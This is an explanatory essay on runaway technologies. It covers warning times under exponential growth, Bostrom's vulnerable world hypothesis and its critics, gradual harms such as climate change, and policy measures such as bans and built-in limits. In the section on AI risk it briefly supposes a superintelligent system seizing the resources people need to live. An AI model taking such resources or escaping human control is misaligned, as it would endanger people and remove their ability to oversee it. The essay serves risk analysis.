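A detector that is a thousand times more sensitive gives people ten more doublings of warning, however fast the process doubles. That is ten more years if the process doubles yearly, but only a little over three hours if it doubles every 20 minutes.

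Real growth can be slower or faster than the formula implies. An S-curve slows near its limit, so a process that starts at a thousandth of its limit reaches only half of it in the time the formula gives for reaching all of it. A self-accelerating process leaves less time than the table shows, because each doubling is shorter than the last. Damage can also come long before the limit, as it would with grey goo that kills by its waste heat.

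The formula also gives the latest point at which people can notice the process and still stop it. If a response takes time L and the doubling time is D, the response has to begin before the process has used a share 2^(−L/D) of the room or materials available to it. Suppose something that feeds on living matter doubles every 20 minutes, and stopping it takes a day. People would have to notice it by the time it had consumed about one milligram of the world's living matter. If it doubled every week and the response took six months, they could wait until it had consumed about 75,000 tonnes, though this might be scattered over the whole planet. Factories that doubled every year would be impossible to overlook five years before they ran out of room or materials, even though they would have used only 3 percent by then.

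Early detection is feasible for automated factories, and perhaps for a slow-growing microbe if laboratories test soil and water for it. A defence against anything that kept doubling every 20 minutes would have to be working before it began to spread, like the patch that protected some computers from the Slammer worm.

Response time includes political delays. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades, because governments have to negotiate the details and may change their minds after agreeing. He adds that the warning time could be negative, for example if people deny the danger or if explaining it would teach others how to cause it.

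The best warning comes before growth starts. Fermi's group measured how close their nuclear pile was to a self-sustaining chain reaction before it reached that point. Taking a similar measurement is much harder for mirror bacteria, because researchers can test only isolated molecules.

### Why runaway technologies might come first

Societies usually learn to manage a technology from its accidents, which takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about how AI could speed up research, includes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. In this version, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after it launches the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part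 in the negotiations, wrote after the real crisis that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, some preparations have to be made in advance, such as agreements to share power once AI has overtaken people. That is plausible, because rivals have more reason to agree while none of them knows who will win.

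Mistakes with a runaway technology may also be permanent. Unlike a faulty car, a gene drive can't be recalled once it has spread through a wild species.

Another reason to give these technologies priority is that one careless or malicious person may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or various shades of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and inventions can't be undone.

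Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

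The main example is "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If n people can do this, and each has an independent chance p of doing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each person with the ability to attack has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so. The chance of at least one attack is 0.1 percent if a thousand people have the ability, 63 percent if a million do, and over 99.99 percent if ten million do. Persuading half of the would-be attackers to give up would lower the last figure only to 99.3 percent.

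Self-replication makes the problem worse. Bostrom imagines two weapons, each of which a team of five could make in a year. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, but if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough. An accidental release could do the same harm.

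Finally, whoever is first may gain a large advantage. By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because submarines were hard to find. Bostrom points out that if submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation, and fear of this could have started a war. Fast doubling creates a similar pressure. A side with a six-month lead would produce only 1.4 times as much as its rival if production doubles every year, but 64 times as much if it doubles every month.

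### Criticisms of the vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom argues that making a vulnerable world safe would require states to have far stronger powers to prevent crimes and enforce global agreements. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts the authorities to suspicious behaviour. Such a system would take years to build, but instructions for a weapon could spread in days, so states might build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom says this could help despots, and he doesn't conclude whether it would be worthwhile overall.

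*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, questions whether the danger is growing. Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, and he quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked and found no strong trend. The lack of a trend is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but weak evidence against a sudden rise caused by a single new discovery. The record of explosives over about a thousand years before 1945 gave no sign of the atomic bomb.

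Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary planet. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But once chemists learn to make oxygen and an intense spark, they can start a fire that burns through the coating, breaks down the carbon dioxide for more oxygen, and spreads across the sand. Nothing in the planet's long record of safety would have warned its inhabitants. Nielsen doesn't claim that the Earth is like this.

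Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which ones lead to dangerous capabilities and avoid those. Bostrom partly allows for this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour. But a map could also help people who want those capabilities. Nielsen recalls that a physicist worked out a simple bomb design after the weapons designer Ted Taylor hinted at it in an interview.

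The proposed surveillance attracts the strongest criticism. Ćirković warns that it could radicalize people and create more of the attackers it is supposed to stop. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that an authoritarian state could take over the system. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers and then keep those powers. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that the more emergency powers an executive used, the more people died, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a global security elite would act in humanity's name while serving its own interests.

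These objections weaken the case for total surveillance more than the hypothesis itself, because a world can be vulnerable even if such surveillance would make it worse.

### Unknown odds and false alarms

A measure that stops a technology is worth its cost if

p × H > B

where p is the chance of a disaster that the measure would prevent, H is the harm and B is the benefit people give up. If H is human extinction, even a tiny p seems to justify almost anything. Cremer and Kemp object that for such risks p is usually a guess. Changing the guess from one in a hundred to one in a million makes the left side 10,000 times smaller, and no data can show which guess is right. They suggest ignoring dangers that fail some basic test of plausibility.

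The inequality is still useful when B is small. Mirror organisms have so few foreseeable benefits that even a low probability of disaster justifies a ban. Gene drives might prevent many deaths from malaria, so the probability of disaster, p, has to be much higher to justify giving them up.

A false alarm does little harm if researchers can check it quickly. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which showed that it would not, and the first test confirmed them. But calculations can also miss a danger. Bostrom recounts that scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more than the other form.

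Checking takes longer when it requires experiments on living things. Biologists limited the downsides of their caution about recombinant DNA by pausing only some experiments and relaxing the rules as evidence came in. Hanson worries that governments handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to nanotechnology scenarios as an example.

### Harm that never forces a decision

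Fossil fuels show how much harm a technology can do without any sudden change. The chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C, roughly twice the usual modern estimate. When Charles Keeling began regular measurements in 1958, carbon dioxide was at about 315 parts per million, 35 above its pre-industrial level. It is now more than 140 above the pre-industrial level, so the excess has doubled about every 33 years.

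The warning-time formula gives a very long warning for climate change. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than half. Each year adds only two or three parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air, so one more year of delay never looks decisive. But companies build power stations that last for decades, and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

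Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers gradual dangers as well as sudden ones, including a worse version of global warming. In that version, no single person can do much damage, but billions of people each gain a little from doing something that is ruinous in total. Bostrom thinks that saving less than 1 percent of their income might be enough to tempt half the world's population to do it.

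*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction for AI. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources people need to live. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automated propaganda has destroyed public trust and nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs are gone. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and governments are too divided to respond together.

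The example is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out, but replies that today's societies depend on one another far more. The COVID-19 pandemic supports this point, though societies recovered from it. The example is more useful for showing that a slow process can end suddenly. Anyone who watched only for sudden technologies would notice the blackout but miss the years of damage that made it fatal.

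Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that this could happen without any dangerous invention, if useful technologies make society depend on more and more things at once. A farm that once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals now needs satellites, computer chips and remote servers. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

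1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

If a system needs all 100 of its parts, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 percent chance of failing that year. Backups can greatly lower this risk, and engineers have used them to make computer networks robust. Manheim worries that competition rewards efficiency more than spare capacity, and that engineers prepare mainly for the failures they expect.

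### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (David Collingridge, 1980) describes a problem that applies to both sudden and slow dangers. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

Fossil fuels fit the second half of the dilemma well but the first half less well, because Arrhenius published his calculation before there were many cars or power stations. Hardly anyone treated it as a warning, and Arrhenius himself thought a warmer climate would be pleasant.

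A slow technology usually leaves a long period in which people know something about the harm and can still act. Governments removed lead from petrol during such a period, although they took decades. A runaway technology may leave no such period, because the first clear evidence of harm could be growth that nobody can stop.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the dilemma by staying below the threshold while they learn about the effects, as Fermi's group did. Biologists could test gene drives that fade out, or expose animals to single mirror molecules. Such experiments give incomplete information, but a mistake in one would not spread.

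### Which measures have to come first?

| Measure | Example | What could defeat it | When it has to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a capability | No complete mirror organism | One group that ignores the ban | Before anyone has the capability |
| Withheld closure | Factories that have to import their chips | Someone who makes the missing part | When engineers design the system |
| Built-in limits | A gene drive that fades out | A mutation, or a rival design without the limit | When engineers design the system |
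| Monitoring | Testing soil and water for a new microbe | Growth faster than the response | Before the threshold if growth is fast |
| Gradual regulation | A tax on carbon | Lock-in, or growth faster than lawmaking | Can start after the technology has spread |

Bans work best on capabilities that require something scarce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are so hard to make. Bostrom thinks that if nuclear weapons were easy to make, a ban on nuclear physics would fail because students would guess the secret and scientists abroad would rediscover it.

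Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers dismiss bans too readily. After the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, a 1976 treaty banned the hostile use of weather modification. The treaty seems to have curtailed further research, which is encouraging, but such weapons were probably easier to give up than something that promised a decisive military advantage.

Bostrom prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the defences come first. Cremer and Kemp question whether steering many connected technologies around the world would be easier than banning a few. Steering probably isn't easier, but governments can do both, for example by banning mirror organisms while paying for better ways to detect them.

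Unlike a ban, withheld closure (keeping a system dependent on a part it can't make) can still work after the system has begun to copy itself. If automated factories depend on imported chips, cutting off the supply stops their growth. Bostrom suggests something similar for biology, with a few closely monitored companies making DNA to order so that DNA-making machines need not be sold to anyone who wants one. The protection lasts only until someone else can supply the missing part, and a competitor has a reason to try.

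Built-in limits also have to be added early, since nobody can add them to an organism that has already spread. They protect well against accidents but poorly against people who want a version without limits.

Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring sudden and gradual AI risks differently. For sudden risks, the proposal is central international oversight of the most advanced systems, with emergency plans, much like the controls on nuclear weapons. Gradual risks would be monitored by many specialized bodies that each watch one part of the economy and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh admits that nobody yet knows which signals would show that society was close to a threshold.

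Gradual regulation suits harms that build up slowly, because lawmakers can correct it as they learn. Nielsen argues that markets provide too little safety, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay, and suggests a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. Taxing harm after it happens would be useless against a runaway catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to collect the tax. The tax would have to be on the risk itself, and setting the rate would still require uncertain probabilities.

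Bans, withheld closure and built-in limits therefore all depend on acting before the threshold, when the evidence is weakest. That favours precautions, like the rules on recombinant DNA, that people can lift if the alarm proves false. Cremer and Kemp's history of emergency powers suggests that governments don't always give up temporary measures, so it would be safer to set an expiry date at the start and require new evidence for any extension.
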